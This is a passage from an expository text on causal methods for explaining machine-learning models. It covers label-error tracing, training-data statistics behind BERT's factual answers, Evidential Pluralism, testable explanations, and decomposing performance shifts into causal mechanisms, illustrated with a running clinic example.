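Abraham and colleagues conclude that BERT has captured the real effects. That conclusion is fair for food and noise, but BERT seems to give too much weight to service and ambiance.

The main purpose of the dataset is to test explanation methods. For each pair of reviews, the method predicts how the classifier's output will change, and its error is the distance between the predicted change and the actual one:

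error = average of Dist(f(edited review) − f(original review), predicted change).

Abraham and colleagues used three distances, which compare only the direction of the change across the five star ratings, only its size, or both. They trained the classifier on one text from each group of related reviews, so that it couldn't learn the effects directly from the edits.

A baseline included for comparison did best at capturing both the direction and the size of the changes in the classifier's output. To predict the change if the food were bad, it finds a different real review with bad food and the same judgements on the other three aspects, then subtracts the classifier's output for the original review from its output for this one. INLP, which removes a concept from the network's internal representation, tied with the baseline on direction. The S-Learner, a simple model that predicts the classifier's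 output from the four aspects, was the only other method to match the best result on any measure. TCAV and a version of SHAP for concepts did worse.

Abraham and colleagues find it remarkable that such a simple method performed best, but it had the advantage of receiving the direction of the change and estimates of all four aspects, while TCAV, the version of SHAP and INLP received neither. They list the method as having no control for confounding, but choosing a review that matches on the other three aspects is a form of adjustment. The result is therefore evidence against several complicated methods, but not against causal reasoning.

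It's less clear that the rewritten reviews are what the diners would have written. The worker wasn't at the restaurant and was told to keep the rest of the text constant, but a diner who had been served a terrible lobster might also have been less patient with the waiter. The experiment is the right one for measuring how the words affect the classifier, but it gives only the worker's informed guess at how a bad lobster would affect the prediction. That guess is probably better than a VAE's, because people know that a bad lobster doesn't change the decor, even if the quality of the two is correlated in the data.

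### Finding the labels behind an error

The experiments so far change the inputs to a trained classifier. One can also change the training data to see how the classifier would have differed. Chakarov, Nori and colleagues (2016), in *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks*, use this to trace mistakes back to wrong labels. In their example, a programmer trains a classifier to separate animals from vehicles, but a faulty script has labelled all five cars in the training data as animals. The classifier then labels a new car as an animal. Correcting the label of any one car and retraining doesn't fix this mistake, because the other four wrong labels still outweigh the correction.

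The same thing happens in elections. If 56 people vote for one candidate and 45 for the other, no single vote decided the result, although the votes together did. Chakarov and colleagues therefore ask how often a label would be decisive if other labels had been different. They use the probability of sufficiency again, this time for a label in the training data:

1. Draw an alternative set of training labels, mostly the same as the real ones.
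2. Keep only the sets in which the label in question differs from its real value and the classifier doesn't make the mistake.
3. Restore the label to its real value and retrain.
4. Record how often the mistake appears.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier gives every patient with stained fingers and a cough the majority label among five past patients with both signs. All five were ill, but a clerk recorded four of them as healthy, so the classifier predicts "healthy". Correcting any one of the wrong labels still leaves three "healthy" labels, so the prediction stays the same. To score one of the wrong labels, assume for simplicity that each of the other four labels is equally likely to be "ill" or "healthy". If the label being scored were "ill", the majority would be "ill" in 11 of the 16 combinations of the others. Restoring it to "healthy" changes the majority in 6 of those 11, so its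 score is 0.55. The one correct label scores zero, because restoring an "ill" label can never produce the prediction "healthy".

Retraining thousands of times would take too long, so the program, Psi, approximates it. For logistic regression, it keeps almost all of the original training run and recalculates only the last step with the new labels. For boosted decision trees, it keeps the trees' splits and updates the scores at their leaves. Both shortcuts assume that changing a few labels wouldn't have altered the rest of the training.

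To test Psi, Chakarov and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels in four datasets. In film reviews, they marked every review containing a certain word as negative, and in census data they marked everyone in one demographic group as having a high income. In two artificial datasets, they flipped labels at random. The table shows how many of the labels Psi returned were wrong. It also shows the classifier's error on new cases before the corruption, after it, and after flipping the labels Psi returned.

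| Data and classifier | Returned labels that were wrong | Error: clean, corrupted, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, logistic regression | 58% | 14%, 24%, 19% |
| Film reviews, decision trees | 100% | 18%, 26%, 21% |
| Incomes, logistic regression | 70% | 19%, 25%, 23% |
| Incomes, decision trees | 100% | 18%, 24%, 19% |
| Two separate clusters, logistic regression | 93% | 1%, 3%, 2% |
| Two separate clusters, decision trees | 38% | 1%, 2%, 2% |
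| Concentric clusters, logistic regression | 11% | 47%, 49%, 48% |
| Concentric clusters, decision trees | 18% | 9%, 10%, 10% |

Picking labels at random would give 10% in the middle column, so Psi did very well on the systematic errors. It did badly on the concentric clusters, where random flips had barely increased the error, so there was little added error to trace.

The film reviews also show that the score doesn't measure whether a label is wrong. With logistic regression, 42% of the labels that Psi returned were correct. This isn't necessarily a fault in the calculation, because a correct label can also contribute to a misclassification. In the clinic, the record of a healthy person with stained fingers and a cough makes the software less likely to flag the next ill person with both signs. Changing that record would be a mistake, even though it helps to cause the error. Chakarov and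 colleagues recommend that a person inspect the labels before changing them, and they found that flipping labels with scores below 0.28 made the classifier worse.

### Word counts and factual answers

Even a shortcut like Psi's isn't available for a language model trained on billions of words. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, therefore estimate the effect of the training data without retraining. Asked to complete a sentence about where Barack Obama was born, a model might choose "Chicago" simply because the two names often appear together. Elazar and colleagues test three such shortcuts:

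- Exact match: the model repeats an answer because that very sentence was in its training data.
- Pattern and answer: the model gives the answer that most often follows the wording, whatever the subject.
- Subject and answer: the model gives the answer that most often appears with the subject, whatever the wording.

They drew a causal graph of the whole process. Facts about the world affect how often two names appear together, and these facts and counts affect which sentences people write. The sentences make up the dataset, the dataset determines the model, and the model and the question determine the answer. They then used the graph to decide what to adjust for. For the third shortcut, it is the number of sentences that contain both names:

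P(answer | do(top)) = Σ_c P(answer | top, count = c) × P(count = c).

Here the "top" answer is the one that appears most often with the subject. Elazar and colleagues sorted the counts into five ranges and compared each top answer with the runner-up for the same subject and wording. The web browser Safari, for example, appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256. They also wrote 194 misleading patterns for which the top answer is probably wrong. One is about whom Safari was sold to, and a model that still answers "Apple" is ignoring the wording.

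| Model | Exact match | Pattern and answer | Subject and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 points | 12.4 points | 18.5 points |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| Average of 25 BERT models with different random starts | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained on BERT's data | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

By these estimates, appearing with the subject more often than any other answer does makes an answer about 18.5 percentage points more likely in BERT-base. That is an average, and the effect varied widely with the type of question. Across the 25 BERT models, it was about 58 points for questions about capitals and almost zero for questions about occupations. Elazar and colleagues also tested their method on imaginary models that always used a shortcut or always gave the right answer. The first kind scored 100 by design, and the second scored at most 1.6. Models with random weights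 scored close to zero on two of the shortcuts but between −3.5 and 3.6 on pattern and answer, so small effects in that column mean little.

These controls are good evidence that the method doesn't simply mislabel knowledge as a shortcut, but they don't show that the causal graph is right. Elazar and colleagues built the graph from their own understanding, and they name unrecorded common causes as the weak point. Their adjustment is also rough, because the highest range includes every count above 1,000 and so treats Paris and France (31,535 sentences) like Paris and Germany (3,042). Paris appears with France so often because it is in France, and a model may have learned this fact from many kinds of sentences. It might then answer "France" to a misleading question because the two are closely related, rather than because they often appear together.

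By the check from the previous section, if such a hidden factor were 30 percentage points more common among the top answers than among the runners-up, it would have to raise the chance of an answer by 62 points to explain the whole effect in BERT-base. That is a large increase, but it is conceivable for closely related places. Elazar and colleagues leave a proper analysis of this kind to later work. They mention an experiment on grammatical agreement in which Wei and colleagues retrained several models with different word frequencies. Doing the same with a few thousand facts would be expensive but would answer the question better than any adjustment.

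### When nobody knows how the data arose

Retraining would give firm answers because the experimenter chooses what changes, so no hidden factor can determine it. But it would show only how the algorithm responds to data, not how the original data arose.

Suppose smoking causes both the finger stains and the disease at one clinic, while the stains themselves cause the disease at another. As the previous section explained, both clinics can produce the same records of fingers, disease and cough. The learning algorithm receives only these records, so it will fit the same classifier at both. Changing an input, flipping a label or retraining on half the records will also have the same result at both. A doctor therefore can't find out which clinic she works in from experiments on the records and the classifier, however carefully she controls them.

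Generated images have the same limitation, because the generator is trained on the same records. They can show whether a classifier responds to a concept if they change that concept and nothing else. Goyal and colleagues could check this condition for the pasted objects because they had pasted them themselves, just as Chakarov and colleagues knew which labels were wrong because they had corrupted them.

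No one planted the pattern in the training data for Caruana's pneumonia model. An experimenter could score each training label's influence and find that the low predicted risk for patients with asthma depended on the labels of asthma patients who had survived. Those labels were correct, and flipping them would have recorded survivors as dead. The experimenter would still have had to learn from the hospital about the intensive care that helped these patients survive.

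## Evidence of mechanisms as a complement to statistics

What the hospital knew about how it treated asthma patients was evidence of a mechanism. Evidential Pluralism, a theory in the philosophy of science, puts such evidence alongside statistics. Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed an early version for the health sciences in 2007, and Shan and Williamson, in *Evidential Pluralism in the Social Sciences* (2023), state it for causal claims in general. It has two parts:

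- Object pluralism: to establish that A causes B, one normally has to establish two things. A and B must be appropriately correlated, and there must be a mechanism through which A is responsible for B and which can explain the size of the correlation.
- Study pluralism: to assess such a claim, one therefore normally has to assess both association studies and mechanistic studies, where they exist.

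To "establish" a claim is to have enough evidence to be confident that it is true and that later evidence won't overturn it. This standard is higher than people need for an easy precaution, but it still allows for mistakes. The word "normally" allows for exceptions, such as when a cause is an absence. For example, if a trade goes ahead because a trader's phone is dead and she can't cancel it, no physical process runs from the missing charge to the trade.

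"Correlated" also has a special meaning, which is that A and B remain dependent when one holds fixed every potential confounder, meaning every variable that could plausibly be a confounder on current evidence. Once smoking is held fixed, stained fingers and disease no longer count as correlated, despite the 34% and 16%. But Shan and Williamson define a confounder loosely, as a variable associated with both A and B. Taken literally, that definition includes the cough, and adjusting for the cough gives the wrong answer. So a researcher needs some causal knowledge even to apply the statistical half of the theory.

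The argument for requiring both statistics and evidence of mechanisms is that each makes up for a weakness in the other. Shan and Williamson list twelve explanations of an observed correlation other than A causing B. For example, B may cause A, the researchers may have measured B differently in the two groups, or A and B may both have risen over time, like British bread prices and the sea level in Venice. Evidence of a mechanism from A to B makes these alternatives less plausible. But a mechanism doesn't show that A makes an overall difference to B. Contraceptive pills, for instance, can both cause and prevent blood clots, and statistics are needed to find out which effect is larger.

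### What counts as a mechanistic study

For Shan and Williamson, a mechanism is a set of parts organised so that their activities produce something, a continuous process that carries a signal from one place to another, or a combination of the two. A mechanistic study of A and B looks for some feature of the mechanism that links them, such as an intermediate step. An association study of A and B measures both and tests whether they are dependent, usually controlling for some potential confounders.

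The same study can have different roles for different claims. A study that compares the amount of tar in the lungs of smokers and non-smokers is an association study for smoking and tar, but a mechanistic study for smoking and lung disease. A mechanistic study can use any method, including autopsies, scans, experiments on cells or animals, and simulations. Shan and Williamson's examples from social science include ethnographic interviews about violence by rebel groups and a randomised trial of rules for unemployed people looking for work.

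Raffaella Campaner and Maria Carla Galavotti object that the two kinds of evidence are often entangled and that the distinction leaves out evidence from manipulating things. Defining the kinds by their role answers the first objection, since one study can have both roles. It partly answers the second, because an experiment can have either role.

Researchers have to show that a mechanism exists, that other mechanisms don't cancel it out, and that it operates in enough people to account for the correlation, but they don't have to know every detail of it. This requirement puts the theory at odds with evidence-based medicine, which ranks kinds of study by how much doctors should trust them. One ranking from the State University of New York puts animal and test-tube research below editorials and opinions.

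### Tar, tumours and the clinic's records

Williamson's two-page note *Evidential Pluralism and Explainable AI* (2021) connects the theory with XAI. The clinical application below is an inference from the general thesis.

Even when the clinic records smoking, tests of independence leave four possible causal graphs, including one in which stained fingers lead people to smoke. If the disease is lung cancer, knowledge from chemistry and medicine can determine the direction of every arrow.

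| Link in the records | What people know about the mechanism | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers and smoking | Burning tobacco gives off tar, which sticks to the hand that holds the cigarette | S → F |
| Smoking and disease | Smoke carries chemicals into the lungs that damage the DNA of cells, and over many years some of these cells can grow into tumours | S → Y |
| Disease and cough | A tumour can irritate or block the airways | Y → C |

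Only the true graph contains all three arrows. Tar shows that smoking stains fingers, but it doesn't rule out that stains also lead to smoking. The assumption that the graph has no cycles excludes an effect in both directions. Even so, this is much more than the records alone could show.

The records are still necessary, because the facts in the table don't include the size of the effects. We know from counting patients that smoking raises the risk from 10% to 40%. The mechanism also has to be strong enough to explain those figures. If toxicologists calculated that smoke could add at most 2 percentage points to the risk, the other 28 would need another explanation, such as a gene that both inclines people to smoke and causes cancer. Shan and Williamson think this would also cast doubt on the 2 points attributed to smoke, since whatever explains most of a correlation may well explain all of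 it.

Philosophers disagree about whether doctors needed both kinds of evidence to establish that smoking causes lung cancer. According to Wilde's *Evidential Pluralism in Medicine* (2021), Russo and Williamson said that they did, while Alex Broadbent maintained that association studies alone were enough. Donald Gillies later argued that the history fits at least a modified version of Russo and Williamson's theory. The history of one discovery can't settle what evidence people should require, but if Broadbent is right, the theory's best-known example counts against it.

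### A marker that nobody can explain

In the smoking example, the mechanism was already documented, but a classifier can also use a feature that nobody can interpret. Suppose a network that predicts lung disease from chest X-rays gives a higher prediction whenever a faint band appears near the bottom of the image. The band remains associated with the disease after adjustment for age, sex and smoking. It might show early disease or an old scar that makes disease more likely, or it might come from a flaw in the scanner on the ward with the sickest patients.

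The claim that the band raises the network's prediction is easy to establish. An experimenter can add the band to an image or remove it, and the program that turns the image into a prediction is the mechanism. Only statistics support the claim that whatever produces the band causes the disease. According to Evidential Pluralism, researchers have therefore not established this second claim, although it may be true. The network can still be useful for patients from the same hospital, but a surgeon would have no good reason to remove the tissue that produces the band.

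The theory also suggests that the next step is to work out what each possible mechanism would lead to. If the scanner causes the band, the band should appear when healthy people are scanned on the same machine and disappear when sick people are scanned on another. If the band is early disease, the tissue there should contain abnormal cells. If it is an old scar, it should be visible in X-rays from before the patient fell ill.

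### Trials without a known mechanism

Broadbent and Jeremy Howick argue that association studies are sometimes enough to establish a cause, and randomised trials are the obvious example. The clinic could give soap to a random half of the people with stained fingers. If the two groups later had the same rate of disease, few doctors would insist on knowing how soap works before giving up on washing as a treatment.

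Shan and Williamson accept that a trial can be sufficient, and deny that this conflicts with their theory, which requires evidence that some mechanism exists but not knowledge of what it is. Randomisation makes confounding unlikely, even by factors that nobody has thought of. If a large, well-run trial finds a substantial correlation, and researchers have ruled out non-causal connections, a mechanism is the most plausible explanation left. A trial can also be unnecessary, for example when people know how a parachute works and have seen a few in use.

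This reply succeeds, but it makes object pluralism much less demanding. If the same trial can establish both the correlation and the mechanism, requiring a mechanism adds nothing to what a careful statistician would already require. The theory makes more practical difference where trials are impossible, as with smoking, or where people want to apply a result in a new setting.

Scurvy illustrates the second situation. In the 18th century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed in a controlled study that lemons cured sailors of the disease. But *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) recounts that the remedy kept failing unpredictably for more than a century. Some people had boiled the juice or stored it in copper, and others had replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. No one could explain these failures until chemists identified vitamin C in the 1930s. Lind had shown that his lemons worked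 but not why, and the navy needed to know why to tell which other citrus remedies would work.

### Background knowledge and two views of statistics

A researcher who uses causal discovery could reply that none of this is new. Algorithms such as PC and FCI already let the user forbid an arrow, and doing so was enough to identify the true graph for the clinic. On this view, evidence of mechanisms is just another name for background knowledge.

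Williamson (2025), in *Is causal inference just statistical inference?*, distinguishes two views of what statistics can do. On the weak view, statistics help establish causes. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill held this view in the mid-20th century, and his nine indicators of causation included biological plausibility. On the strong view, finding causes is a purely statistical problem. Williamson thinks the strong view has grown more dominant since about 1990, and gives Pearl's methods and evidence-based medicine as examples.

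Pearl is a poor example. His methods for calculating effects start from a causal graph, and someone usually has to supply part of it from outside. A researcher who supplies it holds the weak view. Shan and Williamson themselves say that graphical causal models can help establish causes within their theory, so the objection is largely right about the methods.

The two approaches differ more in how they treat outside knowledge. An algorithm treats a forbidden arrow as certain, whether it comes from established chemistry or from a guess. In the study of celebrity photographs in the previous section, a language model chose the direction of most of the arrows. Evidential Pluralism requires researchers to evaluate the evidence for such choices as explicitly as they evaluate the data. Its supporters have published a handbook for doing this in medicine, and Williamson has argued that the International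 Agency for Research on Cancer already works in much the same way. Critics such as Mattia Andreoletti and David Teira reply that the extra work has costs, and that regulators should adopt the method only if its costs and benefits compare well with those of other methods.

Williamson also blames the strong view for part of the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings disappear when other researchers repeat the study. He argues that associations often fail to replicate, and that this does serious damage only when scientists have already announced them as causes. This is plausible, but he hasn't established it by his own standard. He describes a mechanism, but his evidence of a correlation is that the crisis and the strong view arose at about the same time, as did many other things.

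### Testing an invented mechanism

A clever person can think of a mechanism for almost any correlation. For example, one could suppose that painting fences leads to smoking, and then to cancer, because strangers mistake people with stained fingers for smokers and offer them cigarettes. Miriam Solomon has pointed out that doctors have made mistakes by trusting mechanisms that were more complicated than they thought. Wilde replies that these doctors relied on mechanistic studies alone, and that association studies would compensate for this weakness. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (2026) goes further and denies that mechanistic studies, or Evidential Pluralism itself, are especially prone to bias.

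Wilde's reply holds only if the two kinds of evidence go wrong independently. A researcher who already believes in a correlation may keep looking for a mechanism until she finds one that fits, and that mechanism then adds very little support. Money can also bias both kinds of evidence. Bennett Holman complains that Evidential Pluralism ignores the economic forces in medicine, and a company that can pay for a favourable trial can presumably also pay for a favourable laboratory study.

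The best protection is to make the mechanism predict something that nobody used in inventing it. If strangers really did offer cigarettes to people with stained fingers, fence painters would smoke more than other people, and in the invented population they don't. Boge and Mosig want to apply this standard to XAI. They defend two theses:

- Descriptive: as part of a wider research process, the outputs of XAI methods can help scientists to understand the real world as well as the model.
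- Normative: for the outputs to do this, scientists should make them, or the explanations they suggest, testable.

The first thesis depends on a distinction between narrow XAI, which explains how a model works, and broad XAI, which can also explain what the model has found in the data. Particle physicists, for example, removed certain physical information from a network's data, and its performance collapsed. This showed what information the network had been using, but not how it used it.

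For the second thesis, Boge and Mosig borrow a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E:

power(E, H) = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)].

The power of a hypothesis H to explain evidence E runs from −1 to 1, and is 0 when H is irrelevant to E. In a good test, one hypothesis explains finding the evidence and its rival explains not finding it. Suppose that early disease and a faulty scanner are the only explanations left for the band on the X-rays, and that they are equally likely. A biopsy would find abnormal cells with probability 0.9 if the band is early disease and 0.1 if it comes from the scanner. Finding them raises the probability of early disease to 0.9, and not finding them lowers it to 0.1, so the power is (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. Another heat map of the network's attention has a power of 0, because the band would light up under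 either explanation.

### Tumours, microsatellites and caffeine

Boge and Mosig discuss three cases from the life sciences. In the first, Schuhmacher and colleagues trained a network to recognise images of tissue that contained tumours, and mapped the areas that mattered most to its classifications. The maps seemed to show the tumours, but the network might have been responding to something else, such as bright pixels. The team therefore stained the tissue with dyes that pathologists use to identify tumours, and the results agreed with the maps. The staining was a proper test because it provided new evidence from the sample itself. Boge and Mosig acknowledge, however, that it improved understanding of the network rather than of cancer.

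The second case concerns tumours with microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. Doctors want to identify these tumours because the instability helps predict whether immune therapy will work. A network by Wagner and colleagues does so with clinical accuracy, and its heat maps highlight mucus-rich areas, among others. Biologists already knew that defects in DNA-repair genes let errors accumulate and that some of the resulting proteins provoke an immune reaction. The maps fit this mechanism, but researchers also relied on it to make sense of the maps. Boge and Mosig conclude that the explanation relied almost entirely on existing knowledge and made no new prediction.

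They think the third case meets their standard. Some drug molecules act on two targets rather than one, and chemists would like to know why. In an earlier study, classifiers trained to recognise such molecules for one pair of targets typically did no better than guessing on another pair, so there seemed to be no general rule. Feldmann and colleagues then used random forests and Shapley values to look for local rules. In several molecules, the atoms with the highest-ranked features together formed caffeine. The forests also misclassified nearly all of the few single-target molecules that contained caffeine, which suggests that their predictions depended on it. A literature search turned up a 2008 study of a different group of caffeine compounds, which also acted on two targets.

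Boge and Mosig say that a real connection between caffeine and dual action was the only reasonable explanation left. The 2008 study makes it less likely that the pattern was a quirk of the original sample. But the single-target molecules show that caffeine isn't sufficient for dual action, and a search for studies that support a hypothesis is a weaker test than an experiment that could refute it. Evidential Pluralism also calls for evidence of a mechanism, and Boge and Mosig don't describe how the caffeine part would bind to both targets. They suggest altering that part of a molecule to see whether the dual action disappears, or comparing many varied chemicals with and without it. Either experiment would give better evidence that caffeine makes a difference. Images of a molecule with the caffeine part attached to each target could begin to show how it contributes to dual action.

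## Whether causal knowledge explains a model's accuracy

The caffeine study began with classifiers that predicted well and used them to learn about molecules. One can also ask the reverse, whether knowing how the data arose explains why a classifier predicts well. A sceptic can argue from the definition of accuracy that it does not. Accuracy is the probability that the prediction matches the outcome:

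P(f(X) = Y) = Σ_x P(X = x) × P(Y = f(x) | X = x).

Every term on the right-hand side depends only on the classifier f and the joint distribution of features and outcome. Two causal graphs that imply the same distribution therefore imply the same accuracy, so the direction of the arrows seems irrelevant.

For the clinic, the calculation only requires counting people:

| Rule for predicting disease | Ill people flagged, out of 250 | Healthy people not flagged, out of 750 | Accuracy |
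|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 750 | 75% |
| Cough | 225 | 600 | 82.5% |
| Stained fingers and cough (the clinic's software) | 153 | 684 | 83.7% |
| Smoking and cough, if the clinic recorded smoking | 180 | 690 | 87% |

The software's 83.7% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because never predicting disease is right 75% of the time and using the stains as well as the cough adds only 1.2 points. The clinic's records also fit four causal graphs, including one in which stains cause the disease, and the accuracy is 83.7% under all four. The sceptic holds that the table already explains this accuracy and that a causal account of smoke and lungs adds nothing.

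### What accuracy depends on

The sceptic is right about the calculation, but someone who asks why the software is accurate may want to know why stains and disease go together, or whether they still will next year. The answers to both questions differ between the four graphs. Suppose stains become random, so that half of all people have them whether or not they smoke, or suppose coughing becomes random, with the same 37.5% of people coughing as before.

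| Graph | Accuracy now | If stains become random | If coughs become random |
|---|---|---|---|
| F → Y → C | 83.7% | 83.7% | 69% |
| F ← Y → C | 83.7% | 78.75% | 69% |
| F ← Y ← C | 83.7% | 78.75% | 83.7% |
| F ← S → Y → C, with S hidden (the true graph) | 83.7% | 78.75% | 69% |

If stains caused the disease, stains assigned at random would still make people ill, so they would predict illness as well as before. Under the true graph, stains assigned at random carry no information about smoking, so the software flags only half of the 225 ill people who cough and half of the 150 healthy people who cough.

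The new accuracy also depends only on f and a distribution, as the sceptic can point out. But the old records don't contain the new distribution, and predicting it requires the graph. Causal knowledge is therefore needed to explain what would change the model's accuracy, though not to calculate its present accuracy.

Explaining a model's accuracy can also be misleading. If nobody had ever smoked, the software's accuracy would rise to 88.2%, but the software would be useless, because only 10% of people would be ill and never predicting disease would be right 90% of the time. An explanation of the software's success should compare it with a simple alternative, as the table of rules does.

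### Importance measured by loss

Several popular tools explain a model's performance by dividing it among the features. One is permutation importance, the shuffling measure from the section on observational data, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. Another removes a feature, refits the model and compares the results. SAGE, which Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2020, applies the Shapley formula to the model's performance instead of to a single prediction. Its v(S) is the improvement in performance when the model is given only the features in S and its predictions are averaged over the others.

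SAGE normally uses a smoother measure of loss than the error rate, but accuracy is enough to show how it works. Knowing only the fingers never brings the average prediction above one half, so accuracy stays at 75%. Knowing only the cough gives 82.5%, and knowing both gives 83.7%. The fingers therefore add 0 percentage points if they come first and 1.2 if they come second, for an average of 0.6.

| Measure | Stained fingers | Cough |
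|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 4.95 points | 14.7 points |
| Remove and refit | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| SAGE, with accuracy | 0.6 | 8.1 |

Permutation gives the highest numbers because the software keeps applying its old rule to the shuffled entries, whereas a refitted model can rely on the cough instead. All three rows are correct, but they measure slightly different things. For a clinic that wants to stop recording stains, the relevant figure is 1.2.

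None of these measures uses a causal graph, so they show how much the model's success depends on an association. Under the true graph, shuffling the entries for stained fingers happens to lower accuracy as much as making real stains random. If stains caused the disease, shuffling the entries would still lower accuracy by 4.95 points, but making real stains random would not lower it.

CXPlain, a method by Patrick Schwab and Walter Karlen, trains a second model to estimate how much the loss rises when a feature is missing. It is based on Granger causality, an idea from economics in which one thing "causes" another if it comes earlier and helps to predict it. Zečević and colleagues point out that this is very different from causation in Pearl's sense, and that CXPlain's explanations are not guaranteed to be causal even when a structural causal model is available. They give the example of a classifier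 trained on images with watermarks, which can be highly accurate on test images with the same watermarks yet fail without them. A loss-based measure would correctly rank the watermark as important, but the score would not show that the accuracy depended on how the images were prepared.

### Tracing a change to the mechanisms behind it

When accuracy falls, causal knowledge can help to find out why. The basic method comes from Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, which concerns changes in data rather than in a classifier's performance. A causal graph lets one write the joint distribution as a product with one factor per variable, P(variable | its direct causes). They call each factor a causal mechanism. Given old and new data, one can replace some mechanisms and keep the others:

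P_T(x) = Π_{j in T} P_new(x_j | parents of x_j) × Π_{j not in T} P_old(x_j | parents of x_j).

T is the set of mechanisms that have changed. The method replaces the old mechanisms with the new ones in some order, records how much the quantity of interest changes at each step, and averages over all orders with the Shapley formula. It assumes that the graph is known and stays the same, and that mechanisms can change independently of one another.

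Budhathoki and colleagues applied their method to the difference in income between men and women in the 1994 US census data, treating the two groups as the "old" and "new" populations. They used 30,718 records and three variables. The PC algorithm found which variables were linked, and they chose the directions themselves: education affects occupation, and both affect income. Almost all of the difference in the share earning more than $50,000 came from the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same education had different jobs. The mechanisms for education and income contributed close to zero.

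This is more informative than saying that occupation predicts income, but with only three variables, it is easy to overinterpret. Budhathoki and colleagues mention that women more often take on parenting and care for relatives. If such duties affect both the jobs people take and what they earn in them, they are a hidden common cause that the graph omits. Budhathoki and colleagues also warn that the data can't identify the shares unless they identify the graph.

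Even with the right graph, the estimated shares can be wrong, because two samples from the same population always differ a little and the calculation will assign some of that difference to mechanisms that haven't changed. Budhathoki and colleagues first test whether a variable still depends on which sample a case came from once its direct causes are known. If it doesn't, they assign its mechanism a share of zero. The choice of model also matters. In simulations where every relationship was linear, linear regression recovered the shares well from 500 observations, while boosted trees did worse, and their errors grew with the size of the shift.

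Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, use the same idea to explain a change in a model's performance. The value of a set of changed mechanisms is

Val(T) = performance under P_T − performance under the old distribution,

and the Shapley formula divides the total among the mechanisms. Their assumptions are that the graph is known, that the data include every variable in it, and that the new data contain no kind of case that was missing from the old.

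Suppose that in a later year the clinic's patients have random stains, and a cold is going around, so 60% of healthy people cough instead of 20%. The software's accuracy falls to 63.75%.

| Mechanisms that have changed | Accuracy | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0 |
| Stains | 78.75% | 4.95 |
| Cough | 70.5% | 13.2 |
| Both | 63.75% | 19.95 |

The change in stains lowers accuracy by 4.95 points if it comes first and by 70.5 − 63.75 = 6.75 points if it comes after the change in coughing, so its share is the average, 5.85. The change in coughing lowers accuracy by 13.2 points if it comes first and by 15 if it comes second, so its share is 14.1. The shares add up to the full loss of 19.95 points, although the separate losses add up to only 18.15. The extra 1.8 points arise because each change lowers accuracy more when it follows the other, and the Shapley formula divides them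 equally between the two changes.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the middle rows from real data by reweighting the old cases. To imitate the cold, for example, one counts each healthy person with a cough three times, because 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each healthy person without a cough as half a person. In practice the weights are unknown, so the researchers train classifiers to tell old cases from new ones and derive the weights from these classifiers.

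A large change in the data may have little effect on a model's accuracy. Budhathoki and colleagues measure the change in the data with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of the difference between two distributions, because it splits into one term per mechanism. By that measure, the cold accounts for 56% of the change in the clinic's data and the stains for 44%, but the cold accounts for 71% of the loss of accuracy and the stains for 29%. A mechanism can have a negative share of the loss if its change improves accuracy.

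### How much the graph matters to the answer

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model's error increases by exactly the same amount whether X causes Y and the average of X rises, or Y causes X and the average of Y rises. The increase should be attributed to the mechanism for X in the first case and the mechanism for Y in the second, so the performance figures alone aren't enough to identify the mechanism responsible.

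In the clinic, even complete records of fingers, disease and cough do not show which mechanism changed. In the later year, 25% of people with stained fingers are ill, and so are 25% of those without. A doctor who believes that stains cause the disease has to conclude that they have stopped causing it, and will attribute the 5.85 points to a change in how people fall ill. The shares are the same size as before, but she assigns them to a different mechanism. She will look for a change in people's lungs when she should be looking at what they do with their hands.

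In their main case study, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care, using patients from four hospitals in the American Midwest. They then applied it to four hospitals in the South, using only 250 patients to imitate a new deployment. Because earlier work had found little loss of performance between such regions, they removed many older patients from the Midwestern data. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. Their method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to the change in age distribution.

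They then collected more data on older Midwestern patients and retrained the model. Its performance in the South improved by 10.8%, and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. Retraining on the southern patients alone, or on both regions together, helped less. The attribution can therefore lead to a useful repair, and the method also detected the shift they had created, which is reassuring. But nobody knows the correct share for age, let alone for the other mechanisms. The assumed graph also drew on earlier causal discovery in the same database.

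Zhang and colleagues' second case study shows how easily the choice of graph can pass unnoticed. Linear models were each trained to recognise tumours in tissue images from one of five hospitals, and each lost accuracy at the others. Zhang and colleagues assumed an arrow from the image to the label, because pathologists had produced the labels by looking at the images. Under that assumption, most of the loss came from differences in the images and little from differences in how the labels depended on them. This is a reasonable graph of the labelling, but a tumour also changes how the tissue looks, so someone interested in the disease would draw the arrow from the label to the image. The possible explanations would then be differences between hospitals in how common tumours are and in how tumours and healthy tissue appear. Both graphs describe part of the same data-generating process, and the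 hospital has to decide which part it wants to know about.

Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, try to explain changes in performance without a causal graph. In the simplest version, they first replace the distribution of the features and then the distribution of the outcome given the features. For the clinic's later year, the first step lowers accuracy by 10.81 points and the second by 9.14. Almost half of the loss is therefore attributed to a change in how disease depends on the signs, although how people fall ill hasn't changed. This figure is correct, because a cough is weaker evidence of disease during a cold, but the decomposition doesn't show that the cold is the reason for the change.

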